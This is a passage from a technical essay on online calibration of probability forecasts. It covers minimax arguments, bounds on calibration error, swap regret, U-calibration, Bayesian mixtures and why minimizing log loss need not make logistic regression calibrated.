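Hart's 1995 argument makes this balance explicit using von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers two-player games with finitely many strategies in which both players may randomize. Suppose that for every randomized strategy of the adversary, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected error below a certain value. The theorem then guarantees that the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that keeps it below that value against every adversary. This is surprising because the same step is a fallacy in ordinary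 logic. Hart gives the example that every child has a mother, which doesn't imply that one person is the mother of all children.

It is therefore enough to find a good reply to an adversary whose strategy the forecaster knows, which is much easier:

1. Each morning, calculate the true chance of rain from the adversary's strategy and the record so far.
2. Round it to the nearest of m evenly spaced values. With m = 10, these are 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95. No forecast is off by more than 1/(2m), so over T days rounding adds at most T/(2m) to the cumulative error.
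3. Allow for luck. Over n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from the sum of their true chances by at most $\tfrac12\sqrt n$ on average, because each day's outcome has a variance of at most 1/4 and the deviations on different days are uncorrelated. The total over all m values is largest when each gets T/m days, which makes it $\tfrac12\sqrt{mT}$.

Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cal}_T]\le \frac{T}{2m}+\frac{\sqrt{mT}}{2}.$$

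Raising $m$ shrinks the rounding term and enlarges the noise term. At $m=T^{1/3}$ each equals $\tfrac12T^{2/3}$, so their sum is $T^{2/3}$. With ten forecast values, the expected average error is therefore at most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds, and with 100 values it is at most 0.01 after a million. A more careful estimate of the variance lowers the number of rounds needed for the 0.1 bound from 1,000 to 760.

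The proof shows that a good strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Solving the game by brute force is hopeless because a deterministic strategy must assign a forecast to every possible record of past weather, as Foster and Vohra note in their own version of the proof in *Calibration* (2011). With ten forecast values and 20 days, the number of such strategies has more than a million digits. There are direct methods, and Hart considers the one in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) the simplest. It hedges between neighbouring forecasts, much like the forecaster with the coin. Other efficient methods that reach order $T^{2/3}$ use Blackwell's approachability theorem, which extends the minimax idea from a single payoff to a list of payoffs, here one for each forecast value.

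### Getting below two thirds

For a forecaster who only rounds the true chance, $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate. If that chance varies evenly between 0 and 1, each of the m forecast values gets about T/m days, and reducing the noise in each group to 1/m takes about m² days. To do better, a forecaster must sometimes misstate the chance on purpose. Suppose it has said 30 percent on many days when the chance was 32 percent, so it has rained more often than forecast on those days. On a later day with a 25 percent chance, the forecaster can say 30 percent again. This forecast is five points too high, so on average it reduces the surplus of rainy days by 0.05.

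Qiao and Valiant turned this manoeuvre into a board game in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020). Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, study a variant they call sign preservation with reuse. The board is a row of n cells, all empty at the start, and the players are a pointer and a labeler. In each round:

1. The pointer picks an empty cell, or ends the game.
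2. The labeler may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right.
3. The labeler writes a plus or a minus in the cell.

The pointer tries to leave as many signs as possible on the board, and the labeler as few as possible. Each cell corresponds to a narrow range of probabilities, and the pointer's choice of cell corresponds to the true chance of rain that day. A plus means that it has rained more often than forecast at that value, and a minus means that it has rained less often. The forecaster can reduce a surplus of rain at one value by forecasting that value again on a day when the true chance is lower, so when the pointer picks a cell, the labeler can erase pluses to its right. The signs left at the end correspond to errors that the forecaster did not cancel.

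A labeler who always writes a plus does badly, because every sign survives if the pointer goes through the cells from left to right. The labeler of Dagan and colleagues divides the board into halves and runs a copy of its strategy in each. If the pointer uses one half much more than the other, few enough signs survive anyway. If the pointer keeps switching between the halves, each move to the right erases minuses on the left and each move to the left erases pluses on the right. The harder case is a pointer who spends a long time in the left half and then moves to the right half for good. That move erases every minus on the left, so the labeler can tolerate more minuses and favours them from then on, which leaves fewer pluses on the right. This saves a constant factor each time the strategy halves the board, and over all the halvings the savings multiply to a power of n, so at most about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$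 signs remain after n rounds, for some positive $\varepsilon$.

Dagan and colleagues prove that a labeler this good yields a forecaster with an expected cumulative error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$, the first improvement on the exponent since Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper. Conversely, if the pointer could always preserve a fixed fraction of n signs in n rounds, no forecaster could beat $T^{2/3}$ by more than logarithmic factors.

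Their proof gives no value for $\varepsilon$, and because it relies on the minimax theorem, it doesn't provide a practical way to compute the forecasts. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (July 2026) supplied an algorithm. The procedure of Dagan and colleagues takes the true chance of rain as input each morning. Zhang replaces that chance with an estimate and adds a correction, based on Blackwell's theorem, that stops the differences between estimates and outcomes from building up. The total running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. Theorists consider this efficient, but with constants set to one, a million forecasts would take about 2 × 10²² steps.

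Dai and Fishelson (October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. They simplified the labeler's strategy from four phases to two, which made a computer search for good parameters feasible. They also cut the number of board games that the forecaster plays at once from order $(\log T)^2$ to order $\log T$. Their labeler leaves on the order of $n^{0.966}$ signs after $n$ rounds. If the constant were one, that would be about 620,000 signs on a board of a million cells, so the improvement is narrow. Their proof, too, uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't give an efficient algorithm.

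### How low the error can go

An adversary who flips a fair coin each day to decide whether it rains forces an error of order $\sqrt T$, because even a forecaster who knows about the coin can't predict how far the number of rainy days will stray from $T/2$. For a long time this was the best lower bound. Qiao and Valiant raised it to $T^{0.528}$, and Dagan and colleagues then raised it to order $T^{0.54389}$, the current record. This latest bound holds even for an oblivious adversary, which generates the outcomes without seeing any of the forecasts. The best achievable exponent lies between 0.54389 and 0.66294.

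The table turns the exponents into average errors, with every constant set to one.

| Cumulative error | Average after 1,000 rounds | Average after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $T^{2/3}$ (achievable) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $T^{0.66294}$ (achievable) | 0.097 | 0.0095 |
| $T^{0.54389}$ (lower bound) | 0.043 | 0.0018 |

Hart's bound has a constant of one, so the top row needs no adjustment. The other rows only indicate scale, and the unknown constant in the newer upper bound could easily outweigh the difference between 0.01 and 0.0095. Even with equal constants, the new exponent wouldn't halve the error until after roughly 10⁸¹ rounds. The work of 2024 to 2026 matters because it shows that the exponent can be lower than two thirds, but Hart's numbers are still the relevant ones for anyone who wants calibrated forecasts.

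The improvement also disappears if the forecaster has to be calibrated within several groups of days at once, a requirement known as multicalibration. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that $T^{2/3}$ is then the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In the hard cases, the forecaster can see the true chance of rain, but some groups pick out days on which the forecast is well above that chance and others pick out days when it is well below. Deliberate misstatements then show up as errors within those groups. If the forecaster instead reports the true chance, noise builds up as it does in Hart's proof.

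### Measures that forgive small differences

Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration, which treat nearby forecasts as nearly the same, allow much faster rates. In *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, Qiao and Zheng (2024) used a minimax argument to show that some forecaster keeps the expected distance, summed over the rounds, to order $\sqrt T$. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024) then gave a simple, efficient algorithm that keeps the distance to at most $2\sqrt{T}+1$ on every sequence. Over a million rounds, that bound is 2,001, or about 0.002 per forecast.

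The algorithm is deterministic, which is consistent with the argument about the threshold rule. Against that rule, a forecaster can say 49.9 percent before every rainy day and 50.1 percent before every dry one. If the two forecasts are equally common, this is the reversed forecaster from the valley, which is very close to calibrated by distance but has an expected calibration error of about 0.5 and is no use to the umbrella carrier.

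Whether $\sqrt T$ was the best possible rate for these measures remained open until November 2026. Coin flips don't settle the question, because a forecaster can offset past errors by forecasting slightly above or below 50 percent. Qiao and Zheng showed that the distance then grows only like a power of $\log T$. Their adversary, which flips fair coins and then switches to constant weather at a well-chosen moment, forced an error of order $T^{1/3}$.

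*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) closed the gap, with some of the proof ideas coming from the language model GPT-6 Astra. Its adversary keeps a running total S of rainy days minus forecasts and sets the chance of rain to $\tfrac12+S/(4r)$, where $r=\sqrt T/3$, so a surplus of rain makes more rain likelier. To reduce a surplus, the forecaster must forecast above a chance that is already over 50 percent, and to reduce a deficit it must forecast below one that is already under 50 percent. High forecasts then tend to be too high and low forecasts too low, which raises the smooth calibration error. If the forecaster doesn't compensate, S drifts until it reaches $r$ or $-r$. The adversary then makes every remaining day rainy if there is a surplus, or dry if there is a deficit, so S can't move back toward zero. Either way, the expected smooth calibration error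 is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$, or about 58 over a million rounds.

### Forecasts with many outcomes

All these rates are for yes-or-no events. When there are d possible outcomes, such as which candidate will win or which word will come next in a text, a forecast is a list of d probabilities. Calibration requires that whenever the forecaster gives a particular list, the outcomes occur with the frequencies on it. The number of possible lists grows quickly with d. If every probability is a multiple of 10 percent, there are 11 lists for two outcomes, 92,378 for ten and about 43 trillion for a hundred. The older methods learn about each list separately, and the number of forecasts they need to reach an average error of $\epsilon$ is $1/\epsilon$ raised to a power proportional to d.

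Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, found a method that needs about $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$ days, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. Each day it picks at random from a set of simple forecasters, each of which reports how often each outcome occurred over a recent stretch of days, with stretches ranging from very long to very short. Frequencies from a long stretch are misleading if the mix of outcomes keeps changing within it. But then the shorter stretches inside it must on average be less varied than the whole, as measured by entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally common. Entropy starts at no more than $\ln d$ and can't fall below zero, so this can't happen at every length. With enough different lengths, most of the simple forecasters are close to calibrated.

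For 1,000 outcomes and a very loose target of $\epsilon=0.5$, the formula gives 10¹² rounds, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for $(1/\epsilon)^d$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the formula gives 10³⁰⁰ rounds, which is still far too many to be practical. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025) prove in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* that, when d is large enough, any method needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$, at least $\epsilon^{-1/6}$ in their proof. Requiring calibration within groups makes the problem harder still. According to *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), if the true probabilities vary in s independent directions, the cumulative error grows at least like $T^{(s+1)/(s+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten outcomes whose probabilities vary freely, s is 9 and the exponent is about 0.91.

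These are worst cases, and calibration may be much easier on real text or real elections. Still, no realistic number of outcomes is enough to guarantee full calibration over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words against any sequence. For a yes-or-no question about the same text, such as whether the next word is a verb, the $T^{2/3}$ rate applies again.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

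The forecaster in these theorems uses no information about the weather beyond past forecasts and outcomes, yet it passes the calibration test on every sequence. Foster and Vohra conclude in their 2011 survey that calibration can't distinguish such a forecaster from one who knows the true chance of rain every day.

Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni showing that most cleverer tests would also fail to expose the ignorant forecaster. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and passes, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, every forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are, then some forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on every sequence. The proof reuses Hart's idea. If the adversary announced a randomized strategy, the forecaster could state the probabilities it implies, and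 the test would be likely to pass them because they would be true. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster then has one strategy that works without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, since a forecaster who is unsure which test to expect can treat the mixture of possible tests as a single test.

Dropping one of the theorem's assumptions can make it possible again to tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one. For forecasters with limited compute, the most relevant assumption is that the ignorant forecaster can compute for as long as it likes. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a linear-time test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers. The outcomes encode a number followed by its factors, and the test fails any forecaster that doesn't give high probability to correct factorizations when they occur. An informed forecaster passes easily, but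 an ignorant one may need vastly more computation than the test, because most computer scientists doubt that a fast factoring algorithm exists. The result doesn't extend to the ordinary calibration test, which an ignorant forecaster can pass efficiently.

Comparing forecasters with each other is more practical. A proper loss such as log loss can't serve as a pass-or-fail test, because the lowest achievable loss depends on how unpredictable the weather is, which nobody knows beforehand. It can still show which of two forecasters did better on the same days. If one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein can identify that expert within a fixed number of rounds, to any desired reliability. If neither knows them, the one with the better record may still know very little. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster who sees a rival's forecast each morning can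 remain calibrated and also achieve a lower squared loss than the rival, by roughly the calibration part of the rival's loss, so the winner of a comparison may have done nothing more than correct the other's forecasts.

How much we can infer from a calibrated record therefore depends on how the forecaster produced it. The guaranteed strategies need to see each outcome before making the next forecast so that they can correct for earlier errors. If someone writes down all of next year's rain forecasts on 31 December and they turn out to be calibrated, hedging can't be the explanation. Unless the forecaster was lucky, they must have known something about how often it would rain, though perhaps only the base rate.

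## Regret and its relation to calibration

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, so a user may reasonably ask for a low loss as well. Nobody knows beforehand how low a loss the weather allows, but we can compare the forecaster with alternatives on the same days. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best member of a comparison class $H$, chosen in hindsight:

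$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t)-\min_{h\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h_t,y_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $h_t$ is what the alternative $h$ would have forecast on day $t$. The simplest class contains the constant forecasts, such as 30 percent every day. Under a proper loss the best constant is the base rate, because a constant's average loss over the record equals its expected loss when the true probability is the base rate.

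### Low regret without calibration

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain on half the days and a 40 percent chance on the other half. It rains on 80 percent of the days in the first half and 20 percent of those in the second. On a 60 percent day the squared loss is 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20. The average on the 40 percent days is the same. It rains on half of all days, so the best constant forecast is 50 percent, with a loss of 0.25. The forecaster's regret is therefore −0.05 per day, even though each forecast differs from the observed frequency of rain by 0.2.

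Low regret against constant forecasts doesn't take skill. A forecaster who always states the frequency of rain so far has a regret of order $\log T$ over $T$ days under squared loss, for any sequence of dry and rainy days. Suppose it is dry for 500 days and then rains for 500. The best constant forecast has a total loss of 250, and this forecaster's loss is within 1 of that. But its forecasts stay below 50 percent throughout the rainy half, and its expected calibration error is about 0.35.

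### Swap regret

The forecaster who says 60 and 40 percent could have done better by saying 80 and 20 percent on the same days. Swap regret is the loss that the best such relabelling would have saved:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T=\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell(p_t,y_t)-\ell(\sigma(p_t),y_t)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ can be any function from forecasts to forecasts. Since $\sigma$ may send every forecast to the same number, swap regret is never lower than regret against constants. Here the relabelling cuts the squared loss from 0.20 to 0.16, so the swap regret is 0.04 per day, the square of 0.2.

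This is no coincidence. Take the $n(v)$ days with forecast $v$, and let $f(v)$ be the frequency of rain on them. The best replacement for $v$ is $f(v)$, which removes the calibration part of the squared loss on those days and so saves $(v-f(v))^2$ per day. Adding up over all forecast values gives the identity that Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) use in *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration*:

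$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_T=\sum_v n(v)\,(v-f(v))^2.$$

Over $T$ days, swap regret under squared loss is $T$ times the calibration part of the average daily loss. Swap regret per day is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most the error itself. For example, if swap regret is 0.0001 per day, the expected calibration error is at most 0.01.

Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, extend the identity to every proper loss. In place of $(v-f)^2$ it then has the extra expected loss from stating $v$ when the true probability is $f$. For log loss, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

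$$\mathrm{KL}(f,v)=f\ln\frac{f}{v}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-v},$$

which is about 0.092 for the forecaster who says 60 and 40 percent. The choice of loss matters most for rare events. If a model forecasts one in a million for an event that happens once in 10,000 cases, the squared gap is about 0.00000001, but the divergence is about 0.00036, some 37,000 times as large.

Keeping swap regret low requires more than learning one good forecast. Fishelson and colleagues adapt a method by Blum and Mansour:

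1. Choose $K$ evenly spaced forecast values and run a separate learning algorithm for each.
2. Each day, every algorithm outputs a replacement for its own value, rounded at random to a neighbouring value on the grid so that it is unchanged on average.
3. Find a probability distribution over the $K$ values that these replacements leave unchanged, and draw the day's forecast from it.
4. Charge each algorithm the day's loss multiplied by the probability its value had in the draw.

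Because the replacements leave the distribution unchanged, the forecaster's loss equals the sum of the losses assigned to the algorithms. Each algorithm has low regret against constants, so replacing its value with any fixed one would not have reduced its loss much. The swap regret is then at most the sum of the $K$ regrets, each of order $\log T$ under squared loss, plus a rounding term of order $T/K^2$. The sum of regrets and the rounding term balance when $K$ is near $T^{1/3}$, which gives a squared calibration error of order $T^{1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Fishelson and colleagues prove this for an error calculated from the probabilities in step 3, and Luo and colleagues prove it for the forecasts actually drawn. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the typical gap is 0.01, the same as in Hart's proof.

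### What users lose

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a user always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true, the user's loss is a proper loss for the forecaster. For example, if someone uses rain forecasts this way to decide whether to carry an umbrella, their regret is regret under one particular proper loss.

A forecaster with low regret under squared loss can still have high regret under the loss function of someone who uses the forecasts. The table compares four forecasters in a climate where half the days have an 80 percent chance of rain and the other half a 20 percent chance. The cautious user is the umbrella carrier from before, who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet, and so carries one whenever the forecast is at least 10 percent. The bolder user loses 0.3 and 0.7 in the same two cases,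 and so carries one whenever the forecast is at least 30 percent.

| Forecasts | Squared loss | Expected calibration error | Cautious user's loss | Bolder user's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The forecaster who says 100 and 0 percent comes from a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues. It beats the base rate on squared loss, but the cautious user loses twice as much by following it as by following the base rate. The forecaster who says 60 and 40 percent has the same squared loss and calibration error, but it harms the bolder user, who carries an umbrella every day and would lose 0.05 less by leaving it at home on the 40 percent days.

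In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues say that perfect calibration gives every user "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the average loss a user calculates from the forecasts equals the average loss they incur. For example, a user who believes forecasts of 100 and 0 percent expects to lose nothing and, if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, loses nothing. No regrets means that taking the forecasts at face value is the best way to use them, as described earlier. When stakes differ from day to day, ordinary calibration is not enough to guarantee no surprises. Höltgen proves that a user can predict total utility exactly if the forecasts are calibrated on each set of events that carry the same utility.

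Kleinberg and colleagues study how far forecasts can guarantee low regret without full calibration. They define the U-calibration error as the largest regret against the base rate under any bounded proper loss, so when it is low, every user with such a loss has low regret. It is at most four times the cumulative calibration error when losses lie between −1 and 1. Checking only users with two actions and one threshold, such as people deciding whether to carry an umbrella, gives its value to within a factor of two, because every other user's regret is a weighted sum of theirs.

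A randomized forecaster can keep U-calibration error to order $\sqrt T$ against any sequence, which no forecaster can do for calibration error. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier methods have regret of order $\sqrt T$ even under squared loss, where forecasting the frequency so far achieves $\log T$. If it never rains, one of these methods still forecasts rain with certainty on at least 12 percent of the days, on average, over roughly the first $\sqrt T$ days. The paper's new method instead forecasts the frequency so far plus noise that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. This is enough noise to protect users with sharp thresholds, and its variance adds up to only about $\log T$ over the whole run. The method achieves $\log T$ regret under squared loss while keeping U-calibration error to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic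 factors in the $\sqrt T$ bound.

U-calibration is still weaker than calibration. The forecaster who says 60 and 40 percent has a U-calibration error of zero, because moving a forecast toward the true frequency never increases its average loss under a proper loss. The 60 percent forecast, for example, lies between the base rate of 50 percent and the true frequency of 80 percent. The bolder user does no worse with these forecasts than with the base rate, but loses 0.05 more per day than with a calibrated forecaster who has the same information.

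### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu replace ordinary regret with swap regret to capture that missing 0.05. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 would gain on average from replacing each forecast with the event's frequency on the days that forecast was used. According to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), this gain is exactly the user's swap regret. The loss is zero only for a calibrated forecaster and is at most twice the expected calibration error. It is at least the average squared gap between forecast and frequency because, as *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) points out, one user's swap regret equals that average.

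A user's loss from miscalibration can be much smaller than the expected calibration error. Suppose a forecaster uses 1,000 evenly spaced values 1,000 times each, and each value is off by 0.032, so the expected calibration error is 0.032. A user with a threshold at 50 percent makes a wrong choice only when the forecast and the observed frequency fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This can happen only for the 6 percent or so of forecasts within 0.032 of it. The user loses at most 0.064 on average from each wrong choice, and so at most 0.004 per forecast overall. Hu and Wu extend this argument to all users and give an efficient algorithm whose calibration decision loss, summed over $T$ rounds, is of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

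Swap regret seems a better target than expected calibration error for most people who rely on forecasts, since it measures how much miscalibration harms their decisions. But it is just as hard to estimate from data. When every forecast in a sample is different, a relabelling chosen in hindsight can replace each one with the actual outcome, so even a calibrated forecaster appears to have high swap regret.

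Gopalan and colleagues therefore limit the relabellings. Allowing only slowly varying functions doesn't help, even though the same limit makes smooth calibration error easy to estimate. A function that stays very close to 50 percent can vary slowly and still cross 50 percent between any two neighbouring forecasts, and a user with a threshold there changes action at every crossing. The limit has to be on how often the function can cross a given level. A finite sample is enough for non-decreasing functions, which cross it at most once, and for functions that exceed any given level on at most $r$ separate intervals, though larger values of $r$ require more data. Even $r=1$ covers some rules that aren't monotone, such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20 and 50 percent.

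With the measure SCDL, the user instead acts on rounded forecasts. If SCDL's value is $\alpha$, the user rounds each forecast at random to a neighbouring multiple of $1/m$, with $1/m$ between $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* proves that the user could then have gained at most $4\alpha$ per day from any relabelling of their actions.

### Bayesian mixtures

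A comparison class can contain much more than constant forecasts. A Bayesian mixture starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability of rain for each day based on the record so far. It assigns the hypotheses prior weights that sum to one, and its forecast is the weighted average of their probabilities. After each day, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

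Its regret under log loss takes one line to bound. Multiply together the probabilities that the mixture gave to the actual outcomes on days 1 to $T$. The rescaling factors cancel, and the product is $\sum_h w_h P_h$, where $w_h$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $h$ and $P_h$ is the probability it gave to the whole record. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every $h$,

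$$L_{\text{mixture}}\le L_h+\ln\frac{1}{w_h},$$

where $L$ is total log loss. This holds for every record and assumes nothing about the weather.

If one of the hypotheses is the true source of the weather, the bound also limits the errors in the forecasts. The mixture's expected excess loss over the true source is the sum of the divergences between the true probabilities $q_t$ and the forecasts $p_t$, so

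$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(q_t,p_t)\le\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{true}}}.$$

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) credits Ray Solomonoff with the original result, which it states for a different distance between probabilities. If the hypotheses are computer programs and a program of $n$ bits has a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, the bound is $n$ bits, or $n\ln 2$ nats, the natural units of log loss. Legg and colleagues compare this bound to the number of bits a teacher would need to tell the learner the truth.

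For a source of 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least $2(q_t-p_t)^2$, so the squared errors add up to at most 347 in expectation. Over a million rounds that is 0.000347 per round, and the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.019. If we sort the forecasts into ten bins, the calibration error, meaning the average gap between forecast and frequency, is therefore at most 0.019 plus chance fluctuations, which add no more than 0.0016 on average by the calculation in Hart's proof.

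The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. It allows a root-mean-square error of 0.59 after 1,000 rounds, which is too large to be useful, and still allows 0.19 after 10,000. A program could also produce steady weather for 900,000 days and then change the pattern, and the mixture might make most of its errors after the change.

The averaging is essential to this guarantee. For a learner that follows only the hypothesis with the highest current weight, Legg and colleagues give a bound of $21/w_{\text{true}}$ instead of a logarithm. If the true hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ (1,000 bits), this bound is about $2\times10^{302}$. They note that the actual error is much smaller in many important cases, but a bound of this size is sharp in some examples.

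### When the truth is not in the class

The bound on errors requires the true source to be in the list of hypotheses. If it isn't, the regret bound still holds, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. However, the best hypothesis is then not guaranteed to be calibrated.

Suppose the weather has 80 percent days and 20 percent days as before, and the mixture has two hypotheses with equal prior weights. The first assigns 60 and 40 percent to those days, and the second always assigns 50 percent. The first gains about 0.10 nats per day on the second, so within a few months it has almost all the weight. The mixture's regret never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats in total, but its forecasts never stop being off by 0.2. It loses 0.092 nats per day relative to the true source, or about 92,000 over a million days.

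Legg and colleagues remark that Bayesian learners can behave very badly in such cases. An example is an equal mixture of "always 90 percent" and "always 10 percent" when each day's rain is a fair coin flip. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favor of "always 90 percent" by nine, and each dry day divides them by nine. The mixture therefore forecasts almost 90 percent after a few more rainy days than dry ones, and almost 10 percent after a few more dry days than rainy ones. In the long run, nearly every forecast is about 40 percentage points from the true probability of 50 percent, yet the regret against the two hypotheses never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

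In both examples, adding the right hypothesis with a third of the prior weight would repair the forecasts, at a total cost of at most $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats. The difficulty is knowing what to add. Calibration compares the forecaster with relabelled versions of its own forecasts, and those are usually not in the list. (Logical induction, the subject of a later section, uses traders that can react to the forecaster's own probabilities.)

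### Limited time and memory

A mixture over all programs can't run on any computer, since no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce a forecast. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, analyses a version that a computer could run in principle. It includes only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps or when it runs out of memory. If $g$ is any program within these limits and $n_g$ is its length in bits, then in expectation

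$$L_{\text{mixture}}\le L_{\text{true}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(q_t,g_t)+n_g\ln 2,$$

with $g_t$ the probability that $g$ gives on day $t$. The mixture does almost as well as the best efficient predictor, and the middle term is what the limits cost. It may be small, as Bushnaq observes that people predict many things well with feasible amounts of computing, though he doesn't know why. It can also be as large as possible. Suppose the outcomes come from a cipher with a short key, and no program within the limits can tell them from coin flips. The true source then loses nothing, but the best available hypothesis says 50 percent and loses $\ln 2$ every day.

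The limits apply to each hypothesis but not to the mixture as a whole, so running every program of 1,000 bits means running about $10^{301}$ programs each day. Some computable weather will defeat the mixture however large the computer is. The adversary's threshold rule can be written as a program that calculates the mixture's forecast and then makes the weather go the other way. That program isn't among the hypotheses because it has to run the whole mixture first, which exceeds the time limit. Legg and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can be both practical and able to learn every computable pattern.

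Bushnaq also derives a version for neural networks. The hypotheses are all the settings of a network's parameters within some range, with a uniform prior. The bound replaces a program's length with the negative logarithm of the fraction of settings that give nearly the same probabilities as a chosen good setting on every possible input. It makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it still holds if the data change, provided the chosen setting still predicts well afterwards. If matching the good setting meant getting each of a billion parameters right to within a thousandth of its range, the negative logarithm would be about 10 billion bits. The bound would then require about $10^{13}$ outcomes to guarantee the error of 0.019 that a 1,000-bit source reaches in a million outcomes, even if the good setting gave exactly the true probabilities. Networks usually have many settings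 that behave alike, which could make this term far smaller, but Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate it in practice. The guarantee also covers only the weighted average over all settings, updated after every outcome, so it does not apply to a single setting found by training.

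## When minimizing a loss makes a model calibrated

Developers don't average over every setting of a network's parameters. They choose a proper loss, adjust the parameters to lower it on past cases, and keep the one setting they end up with. Many people expect this to produce calibrated forecasts, for a reason that sounds like a proof:

1. The expected value of a proper loss is lowest at the true probabilities.
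2. Training minimizes a proper loss.
3. A trained model therefore states the true probabilities, which are calibrated.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, found a version of this argument in the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library. According to the guide, logistic regression gives well-calibrated forecasts because it directly optimizes log loss. Step 1 is true by the definition of a proper loss. Step 2 is the problem, because training searches only the functions the model can represent, and the true probabilities are almost never among them. The best of these functions need not be calibrated, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer.

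### A counterexample from logistic regression

Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the total through the S-shaped curve $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The counterexample of Błasiok and colleagues has one input, which we can call a humidity score. Half the days are dry, with scores spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are rainy, with scores spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of rain is therefore 0 percent for scores below −1, 50 percent between −1 and 1, and 100 percent above 1.

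The model's forecast is $\sigma(ax+b)$, and its expected log loss is lowest at $b=0$ and $a\approx1.45$.

| Humidity score | Share of days | Forecast | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 1% to 19% | 0% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 81% to 99% | 100% |

Forecasts in the middle range are up to 31 points off, and the expected calibration error is about 0.12. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives a perfectly calibrated model in the same family, which forecasts 50 percent every day. Minimizing log loss doesn't lead to that setting because its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted model. A forecaster who stated the true probabilities would have a log loss of 0.35.

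Recalibrating by minimizing a loss can fail here for the same reason. Platt scaling multiplies $ax+b$ by one fitted number and adds another, so the corrected model is again a logistic regression on the humidity score. The fitted model is already the best of those, so Platt scaling changes it only because of noise in the held-out data. Histogram binning would remove most of the error, because it can set the forecast in each range to the frequency observed there.

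### The post-processing gap

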